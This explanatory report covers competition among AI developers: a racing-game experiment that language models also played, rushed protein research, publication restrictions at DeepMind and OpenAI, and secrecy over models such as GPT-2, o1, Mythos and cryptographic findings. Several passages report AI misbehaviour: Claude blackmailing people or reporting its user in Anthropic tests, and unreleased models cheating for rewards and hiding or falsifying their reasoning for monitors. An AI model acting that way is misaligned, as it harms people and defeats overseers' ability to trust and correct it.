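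The association is weaker in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. The coefficient there is 0.28, which means the odds are 1.3 times as high, and it falls just short of statistical significance. A rival's move may also have been a response to the player's own earlier moves, so the association doesn't prove that one Unsafe choice caused the next.

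If the pattern is real, it makes the threat of retaliation more believable, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that threat can sustain pacing. But most choices were still Unsafe, even though the players could see every move as soon as both had made it, which is the most favourable case for restraint.

The paper's evidence on falling behind, the subject of its title, is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of lead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% when both players have just chosen Safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead is instead associated with slightly more risk.

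### What the game leaves out

The experiment's biggest gap is that nobody played without a rival. Only the maximum risk varied, so the results can't show whether racing made anyone less careful than they would have been alone.

Setbacks also cost money only to the player who took the risk, so the game included competition for a prize but not harm to others. Players might take more risks if strangers bore part of the cost, or fewer if they disliked harming strangers. Both are plausible, and the experiment gives no evidence on which is right.

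The stakes were also small. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more, so a disaster cost them a few pounds. They decided alone, within two minutes, and answered to nobody. A company has safety staff who can object to a release, customers who can leave and investors who may want it to hurry. These pressures conflict, so a company could be more or less careful than the players.

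### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
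| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite (Google) | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 83% |

People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two. That model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its choices were much closer to the equilibrium than people's were.

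These rates depend heavily on the prompt, so they don't measure each model's caution, let alone its developer's. Pham and colleagues also added a short description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

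It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of who is ahead.

Two of the models also played in larger groups, where the effect of extra competitors was uneven. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Even a steady trend would be weak evidence about how company boards decide on release dates, because a model in this game has no money to lose and plays whatever role the prompt assigns.

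### Biologists racing to publish

Scientists who race for priority have careers at stake, while some of their colleagues do similar work with less reason to hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this difference to study structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most journals require these biologists to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein.

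The archive groups near-identical proteins together and records when each team deposited its structure and when the structure became public. Hill and Stein count a race whenever a second team deposited the same protein before the first team's version became public, so the second team can't have started from the published result. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), they found that the losers get 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals.

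The archive also scores every structure by fixed formulas. Hill and Stein combine three of these scores into a quality index. The scores measure how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the finished structure predicts data the team set aside while building it, and how many angles in the protein chain are implausible. The index measures how well a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance or the scientists' fame.

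Hill and Stein couldn't observe which teams feared a rival, so they ranked proteins by how much attention each was likely to attract. They predicted this from facts biologists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking were over 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and teams took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure. Their structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is roughly the gap between an average structure and one that is worse than three quarters of the others.

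Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap between promising proteins and others by only about 10%. This suggests that differences in difficulty explain little of the gap. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remained among projects led by the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't fully explain it.

The more convincing check uses the structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many different proteins as possible. They publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear that a rival will publish first. Their structures were also of lower quality for promising proteins, but the gap was much smaller than at other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two gaps, 0.4 standard deviations,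 to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate because the public groups may also race to some extent.

The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average, and their structures were no worse. Part of the reason is that they rarely wrote a paper before depositing their structures and tended to work on simpler proteins. But the comparison shows that fast work isn't necessarily poor, so a short schedule alone would be weak evidence of carelessness.

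The study also found, awkwardly for its argument, that structures from recorded races were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein reply that a recorded race is a poor guide to whether a team feared one. Fewer than 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a recorded race, yet biologists in their survey put the chance of a rival at 57% even for a project of modest importance. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the main result depends on comparing important proteins with unimportant ones.

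### What scientists say they would do

The same survey avoids this problem by varying the competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with preliminary results. They told some that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10% chance) and others that one was very likely (more than 90%). Those told a rival was very unlikely said they would need 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for the other group.

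The effect on care was much smaller. Scientists who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower on an index of six checks they would make before submitting, which included proofreading and reviewing the literature. The drop was 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones, which are more demanding. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly answered in the same direction, although only about 8% of those contacted replied. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks, in which case the true effect on care is larger.

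Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Much of this work would have been unnecessary if the first teams had taken more time.

One remedy is to reduce the penalty for losing. *Race to the bottom*, the Stanford economics institute SIEPR's policy brief on the research, points to journals that promise to consider a paper even if a competitor has just published the same result. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this lowers enmity, because a team that comes second keeps more of the reward.

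### Crowded releases on Hugging Face

Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, looked for the same effect in AI. They studied 66,935 derivatives, or modified versions, of open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All were released within a year of the model they were based on. The researchers measured crowding by counting how many derivatives of the same base model came out in the same week.

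Derivatives released in crowded weeks received fewer likes from the site's users. Twice as many competitors in the release week was associated with about 4.5% fewer likes (a log-log coefficient of −0.0665), after adjusting for how often users downloaded the derivative and its base model. The coefficient was negative in ten of twelve monthly samples and statistically significant in seven.

The comparison with proteins is weak because Liu and colleagues use likes to measure quality. If fifty similar models appear in one week, each will probably get less attention even if all of them are excellent. Their other main result has a similar problem. Each day of delay after the base model's release is associated with about 0.1% fewer likes, whereas the theory of rushed work implies that extra time should improve a model. Earlier releases had also had longer to collect likes when they were counted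 in February 2026. The study is therefore evidence of competition for attention, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks or safety tests would be needed to show whether the models were worse.

### From scientists to frontier developers

No one has tested whether a frontier developer with a close rival checks its models less thoroughly than it otherwise would. Hill and Stein could answer the equivalent question about biologists because the archive scores everyone's work by the same formulas and because some of the teams had little reason to race. AI developers choose and run many of their own tests, and all the leading ones compete for customers. The results from biology may not carry over in size or even in direction. The threat of losing customers or being sued could make companies more careful, and a biologist who deposits a poor structure is unlikely to face either. But coming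 second may hurt a company much more than losing a fifth of the citations hurts a biologist, which could make companies less careful.

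## Which research findings do developers publish, and which do they hold back?

Managers at each AI developer decide which of its research papers to publish. They have two commercial reasons to hold a paper back. It might help rivals build a better model, or it might make the company's own product look bad. AI research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, where outsiders can see the poor work as well as the good.

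Companies have a motive to withhold some findings because they would help rivals, and others because they would hurt sales. Publishing a faster training method would help rivals, but it would also make the company look good. A study showing that a company's chatbot gives worse medical advice than a competitor's would teach rivals very little, but it could cost the company sales. Withholding such a study also misleads the public more than withholding a method does. If a company runs ten tests, three of which go badly, and publishes every result but none of its methods, readers still learn about the three bad results. If it leaves those out, readers see seven good results and can't tell that any are missing.

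### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times described publication rules at Google DeepMind that were stricter than those Google had reportedly adopted in 2023. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company had added vetting and bureaucracy to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several staff members before publishing.

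Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that showed Gemini's weaknesses beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*. DeepMind also blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid seeming "hostile", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Neither of the motives the scientists described explains those cases well, because a paper on flaws in OpenAI's models would make Gemini look better by comparison. Google may have wanted to avoid provoking similar papers about Gemini, or to keep the flaws from people who would exploit them.

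Waiting six months to publish mainly protects a developer from imitation. Leads in this market last months, so by the time a paper appears, the developer may have gained most of the commercial benefit of keeping the method secret. The delay also makes unflattering results less damaging, since the developer may have replaced the model by then.

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said it was still committed to advancing research while balancing competitive interests, and that it shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. This reply is consistent with the scientists' account, because a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that matter most to rivals or customers.

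Some papers may be missing because of a lack of resources rather than the publication policy. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023, and ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini products now get more resources than research teams. Scientists who can't get computing time write fewer papers under any policy. Some scientists also left because of the policy, and one called a ban on publishing "a career killer". Technology firms first allowed publication because researchers were hard to recruit without it, and Google presumably decided that secrecy was worth losing some researchers.

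In November 2026 the press reported a related dispute over what DeepMind employees may say publicly. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that many employees in London had signed contracts that forbid them to disparage the company, and that dozens joined a staff discussion about the clause. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remain in dispute. The clause doesn't govern which papers DeepMind publishes, but it gives insiders a reason to stay anonymous or say nothing, so the use of mostly unnamed witnesses is not a good reason to dismiss the Financial Times account.

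### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, Wired reported a dispute at OpenAI that involves only the second motive. Four people told the magazine that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. He told colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He declined to comment to Wired and has since joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

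Fear of imitation can't explain this case, because a finding that AI reduces the hiring of young accountants wouldn't help Google build a better model. It could, however, turn voters and legislators against the whole industry. The team's reporting line adds to the suspicion. Its head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reports to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is best known for damage control, including for President Clinton.

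OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered the complaint in a message to staff. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was the leading developer of AI as well as a research institution, and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. He said it should therefore "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander denied that OpenAI suppresses research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

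Friedlander's reply is compatible with the complaint, since a growing team can still withhold its most damaging findings. Kwon's is more revealing, because if researchers may publish a problem only together with a solution, the hardest problems will stay private the longest. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, includes an account from a former OpenAI policy researcher who described such a rule of thumb and said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. That researcher may also have been one of Wired's four sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

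Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, made an earlier complaint when he left in October 2024. He said the limits on publishing had become too much for him, and blamed the company's prominence and the many angles from which it reviewed its output. OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved its economists elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024).

Given all this, OpenAI's managers probably worried about how the company's research would look. It is harder to tell whether they suppressed good work. A manager who turns down a study of job losses may be protecting the company or may think the study is weak, and outsiders would need to read the unpublished papers to know which.

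### Is Anthropic different?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, the kind of message OpenAI's economists reportedly found hard to publish. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that favour it. Bad news about AI in general can help a company that markets itself as careful, so Amodei's warnings don't show how Anthropic treats bad news about its own products.

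A better test is whether Anthropic publishes findings that make Claude look bad, and it has published tests in which Claude blackmailed people or reported its user to the authorities. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that newspapers then vilified Claude, although other companies hadn't published such tests. Another reader replied that Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a feature, and a third quoted the system card, where Anthropic called it a concerning extreme. Whoever was right about the coverage, publishing such results is risky because a company that finds and reports a flaw can seem worse than one that has the same flaw but never looked for it.

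Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and one in 2025, described nearly the same practice to the essay's author. The first said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The second said researchers were mostly free to publish but considered whether a paper would be useful enough to justify the effort of writing it. Both accounts are favourable and come from people who worked there. There is little public testimony either way about Meta and xAI, which reflects who talks to journalists and essayists more than what the companies withhold.

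### What publication counts show

Counting published papers avoids relying on insiders. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public database, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They then used a second list of keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

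To avoid counting joint papers several times, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. They also added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, which made a large difference because OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers. They didn't do the same for Meta, so its total of 64 papers, the same as OpenAI's, is surely too low.

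By this count Google DeepMind published about 185 generative-AI papers a year, so its claim to share hundreds of papers a year across all fields is believable. Its output fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than that of any other institution except possibly Meta. The drop fits the Financial Times account, which Strauss and colleagues cite as one possible explanation, alongside DeepMind's shift from pure research to building Gemini.

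But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot to protect. A real drop there would be surprising while the field was growing so fast, so part of the decline may come from gaps in the database, such as recent papers not yet matched to an institution. There is no way to tell how much of DeepMind's drop has the same cause.

#### Conference papers

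In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven kinds of information that others need to repeat the work, including code, data and hardware. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

The share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Over the same period, industry papers became better documented than academic ones, reversing the pattern before 2018. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly academic-style work, or work whose code no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

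Companies' papers may have improved because the companies became more selective about what they publish. Suppose a company writes ten papers and shares code for only four, while the other six describe methods used in its products. If it publishes all ten, 40% of its published papers include code. If it withholds the other six, the figure rises to 100%, although the public learns less.

Industry's share of papers could have fallen without companies publishing less. The conferences accepted ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, and universities may have increased their output faster than companies did. "Industry" here also includes every company with an author at these conferences, most of which have never trained a frontier model.

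In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that the share of papers acknowledging industry funding at ten conferences rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The decline began before ChatGPT came out and before Google reportedly tightened its publication rules, so commercial secrecy following those events doesn't explain why it started. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may be moving to their own publication channels, where papers are just as public but aren't included in conference counts.

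#### What the papers are about

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on topics where deployed AI could do serious harm or expose a company to lawsuits. They found 67 from companies (4% of companies' papers on generative AI) and 217 from universities (6% of theirs). The rates below are their counts for each topic divided by each group's total output.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
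|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on accuracy, including invented facts, at twice the universities' rate, and on influence over behaviour, including flattery, at about the same rate. We would expect much less of this research if companies avoided whatever makes their products look bad. Research on accuracy is unflattering, but customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Companies published at a much lower rate than universities on medicine and misinformation, where universities have the advantage of medical schools and political scientists.

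These numbers are small and the search was crude. The medical search, for instance, looked for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. The study's totals also disagree in places, with one table listing 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for shared authorship and another listing 1,272. Using the smaller totals would raise the two shares to about 5% and 7% but would barely change the comparison.

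More strikingly, universities published little on these topics. They have no products to defend, so commercial motives can't directly explain the shortage. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders lack logs of how people use the models. On this view, companies contribute to the gap more by withholding data than by withholding papers. Logs that reveal harm could also help someone sue the company, so Strauss and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that share them, with limited samples for academics and deeper access for auditors.

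The companies' safety research has concentrated on two kinds of work done before deployment, testing and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Papers on both have multiplied, while risks after deployment stayed a low priority and universities came to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief, common among safety researchers, that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. Researchers who believe this would study models before release even if their company had no competitors.

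The classification probably exaggerates the shift. Each paper could go into only one category, and the model that sorted them put several papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment, even though users encounter both after deployment. The count also leaves out the tests that companies report in system cards.

#### Why counts can't settle the motive

A count of published papers leaves out how many papers a company could have published. If two developers each publish 100 papers, one may have released everything and the other a third of its work. Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. If a laboratory that finishes ten papers a month starts to hold each one for six months, it publishes nothing new for half a year. Its total for the first year drops from 120 to 60, which could look as if it had suppressed half its research. The next year the total returns to 120, so the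 embargo no longer shows in the count even though it is still in force.

Readers also cannot tell why a paper is missing. Medical registries address part of this problem by listing clinical trials before anyone knows the results, so there is a record of trials that are never published. AI developers keep no comparable public list of the studies they start.

### Do developers hoard safety findings?

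Withholding a capability finding slows rivals down, but their models may be more dangerous than necessary if a developer withholds a safety finding. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls delaying important safety research for commercial gain "safety hoarding". A company might want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be the first that can comply when regulation tightens. It might also have found a precaution that works but costs too much, and want to avoid questions about why it doesn't use it.

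The essay cites interviews with self-driving car developers that Sandhaus and colleagues published in April 2025. The developers treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data. One called data "the new gold", because whoever solves the problems first gets to market first. The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. Safety knowledge is worth money immediately to a self-driving car company, because a car that isn't safe enough can't go on sale, while AI developers have sold chatbots with known faults for years.

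One objection to the theory is that a developer can gain by withholding safety techniques that customers will pay for. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data. Buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, though, so developers who withhold findings for the sake of reputation should withhold more research on everyday reliability than on catastrophic risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers who want to slow down even have a selfish reason to share safety findings.

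Insiders' accounts of OpenAI fit this pattern fairly well. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left the company, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm, and that most of this work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both statements can be true because they describe different research. But Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to existential risk. Gao also warned that his own freedom to publish might not be typical.

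Much of the unpublished practical work probably has an ordinary explanation. An engineer who improves a filter for self-harm content by a few percent has helped users, but writing a paper about it could take weeks needed for the next release. The essay's author thinks reasons like this likely explain most unpublished safety research. Competition can still contribute indirectly, since it is one reason the next release is so urgent.

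Developers hold back other findings because they are information hazards, meaning they would help someone cause harm. The clearest example is a working recipe for getting past a released model's safeguards. The same worry can apply to a whole model, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees of the two companies fear their employers' unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Other findings are hazardous mainly because they speed up everyone's progress. Methods that help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check also make the AI more useful, so a company that keeps such a method private may be protecting the public, its lead or both.

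The risk of contaminating training data is a weaker reason to withhold findings. Models learn from public text, and a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people might become more likely to deceive. Alex Turner, who named this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", does not think researchers should stop sharing their views, because their silence would barely change a dataset of trillions of words. A developer can also publish such papers and filter them out of its own training data.

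Private sharing can help distinguish some of these explanations. A company that withholds a finding only because criminals could use it should be willing to tell its competitors in confidence, while a company guarding an advantage would not. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description doesn't appear to include techniques for dealing with them, which a company would most want to keep to itself. The omission may be an oversight or a choice, and the full agreement isn't public.

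Frontier developers almost certainly keep some safety research to themselves, and concern for reputation has probably held back some of it. There is no good evidence that they are withholding major discoveries that would make their rivals' models much safer. The essay suggests letting outside auditors read a company's internal safety research in confidence and certify whether the company shares enough. If auditors were free to report what they found, they could at least say how much goes unpublished and what reasons managers gave. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

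## Is a model or discovery withheld for safety or for advantage?

Keeping a model or method secret withholds it from both competitors and criminals, so outsiders can't tell a developer's motive from the secrecy alone. In 2019 OpenAI gave safety as its only reason for such a decision, but by 2023, when it had products to sell, it also cited competition.

### From GPT-2 to hidden reasoning

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could turn a sentence or two into paragraphs of believable text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It published a paper and a much smaller version but held back the full model, the training code and most of the data. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI began releasing larger versions in May and released the full model in November. By then the feared harms hadn't appeared and alternatives existed.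 For instance, two recent graduates of Brown University had published a replica in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI sold no models in 2019, so it had no revenue to protect, but it did gain publicity. The digital-rights group EFF complained at the time that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model while academics couldn't, and had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure", which security researchers use for keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it and then publishing it. Nobody could fix disinformation that way, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. OpenAI released the full model in November, which resolved the last complaint. The release doesn't show that OpenAI invented the danger, since the company may have misjudged it.

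OpenAI gave both reasons when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. His answer is good evidence that competition mattered more, because a company looks better when it cites safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the missing details were valuable to Google but almost useless to a fraudster, who could not afford to train such a model.

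One safety argument for keeping methods from Google too is that faster rivals make the race more dangerous. Anthropic used similar reasoning in November 2026 when it redacted evidence from a METR report on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers. This argument is very hard to separate from self-interest, because a company guarding its lead would do the same thing. But by late 2024 anyone could download models about as good as GPT-4, and OpenAI still hadn't published the missing details. Competition or habit explains that continued secrecy better than safety does.

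In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users saw only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI said that it wanted to read the raw reasoning for signs of deception, and that this works only if training doesn't teach the model to make its reasoning presentable. It didn't want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason. A rival could have trained its own model on thousands of o1's worked solutions, which teach a model much more than answers alone.

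The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI left the reasoning unpolished, but not why it hid the reasoning from customers, since its staff can monitor the text either way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that displays all its reasoning. Within three weeks OpenAI was showing users more detailed summaries, and its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that showing everything would help competitors copy the model. That August OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, whose raw reasoning anyone can read, and warned developers not to show that reasoning to users unfiltered. OpenAI evidently accepted the risk of exposing raw reasoning in models that were less worth copying.

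Google and Anthropic both showed their models' raw reasoning in early 2025 and switched to summaries that May. All three companies also sell their leading models without disclosing the models' size or full training method.

### Strong models for selected customers

In 2026 developers again began to withhold whole models, this time over a more specific danger. On April 7 Anthropic offered a preview of its Mythos model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June Anthropic announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for wider release.

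Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this approach selective access and points out that it lets developers control their models while still selling them. Restricting access keeps the models from criminals, but it also gives developers power over the cybersecurity industry. A security firm with access to the best model can find flaws that its competitors miss, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

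OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how quickly a restriction can change. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of hacking risks, as Axios notes in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It was also rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, but that it would soon release the model broadly and at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

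Rules from 2023 may well have needed rewriting, because the dangers they describe were hypothetical at the time. But a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it can expect suspicion, especially when it is preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and to convince governments that their models were safe.

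In August Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plan to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If so, Anthropic didn't withhold it for safety or secrecy, but still benefited from having a better model than its customers could buy.

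By November the gap between internal and public models had grown. More than two dozen sources told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The stronger models had become better at cheating to get the rewards they were trained to collect. Some also hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

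Executives could put profit first by releasing these models, as the employees feared, or by keeping them internal. A developer that reserves its best model for its own researchers may improve faster than its rivals, and one option under discussion was to sell products built with such a model without giving customers access to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If the strongest models stay internal, the deployment lag never ends, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

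### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did.

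The New York Times reported that the request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The agency had reportedly also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The NSA has since pushed back on these reports and said it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

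On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

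Safety concerns explain the secrecy about methods better than the secrecy about dates. Someone who knew the method could attack systems that millions of people still use. A foreign laboratory might learn something from the dates about how hard the problem was, but the dates would also show how long the companies and the government had waited before warning anyone.

Anthropic treated another result differently. On November 30 it published an attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new standards, two weeks after showing it to outside cryptographers. They concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack was theoretically important but far beyond practical reach. It requires far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. A company worried about safety would publish an attack that nobody can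 carry out and withhold findings about systems in use, as Anthropic did. The choice was also good for business, because the published attack demonstrated the model's ability and the withheld findings suggested that it could do even more.

The companies cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser in their statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She wrote that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and that mathematical discoveries won't stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting encryption, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

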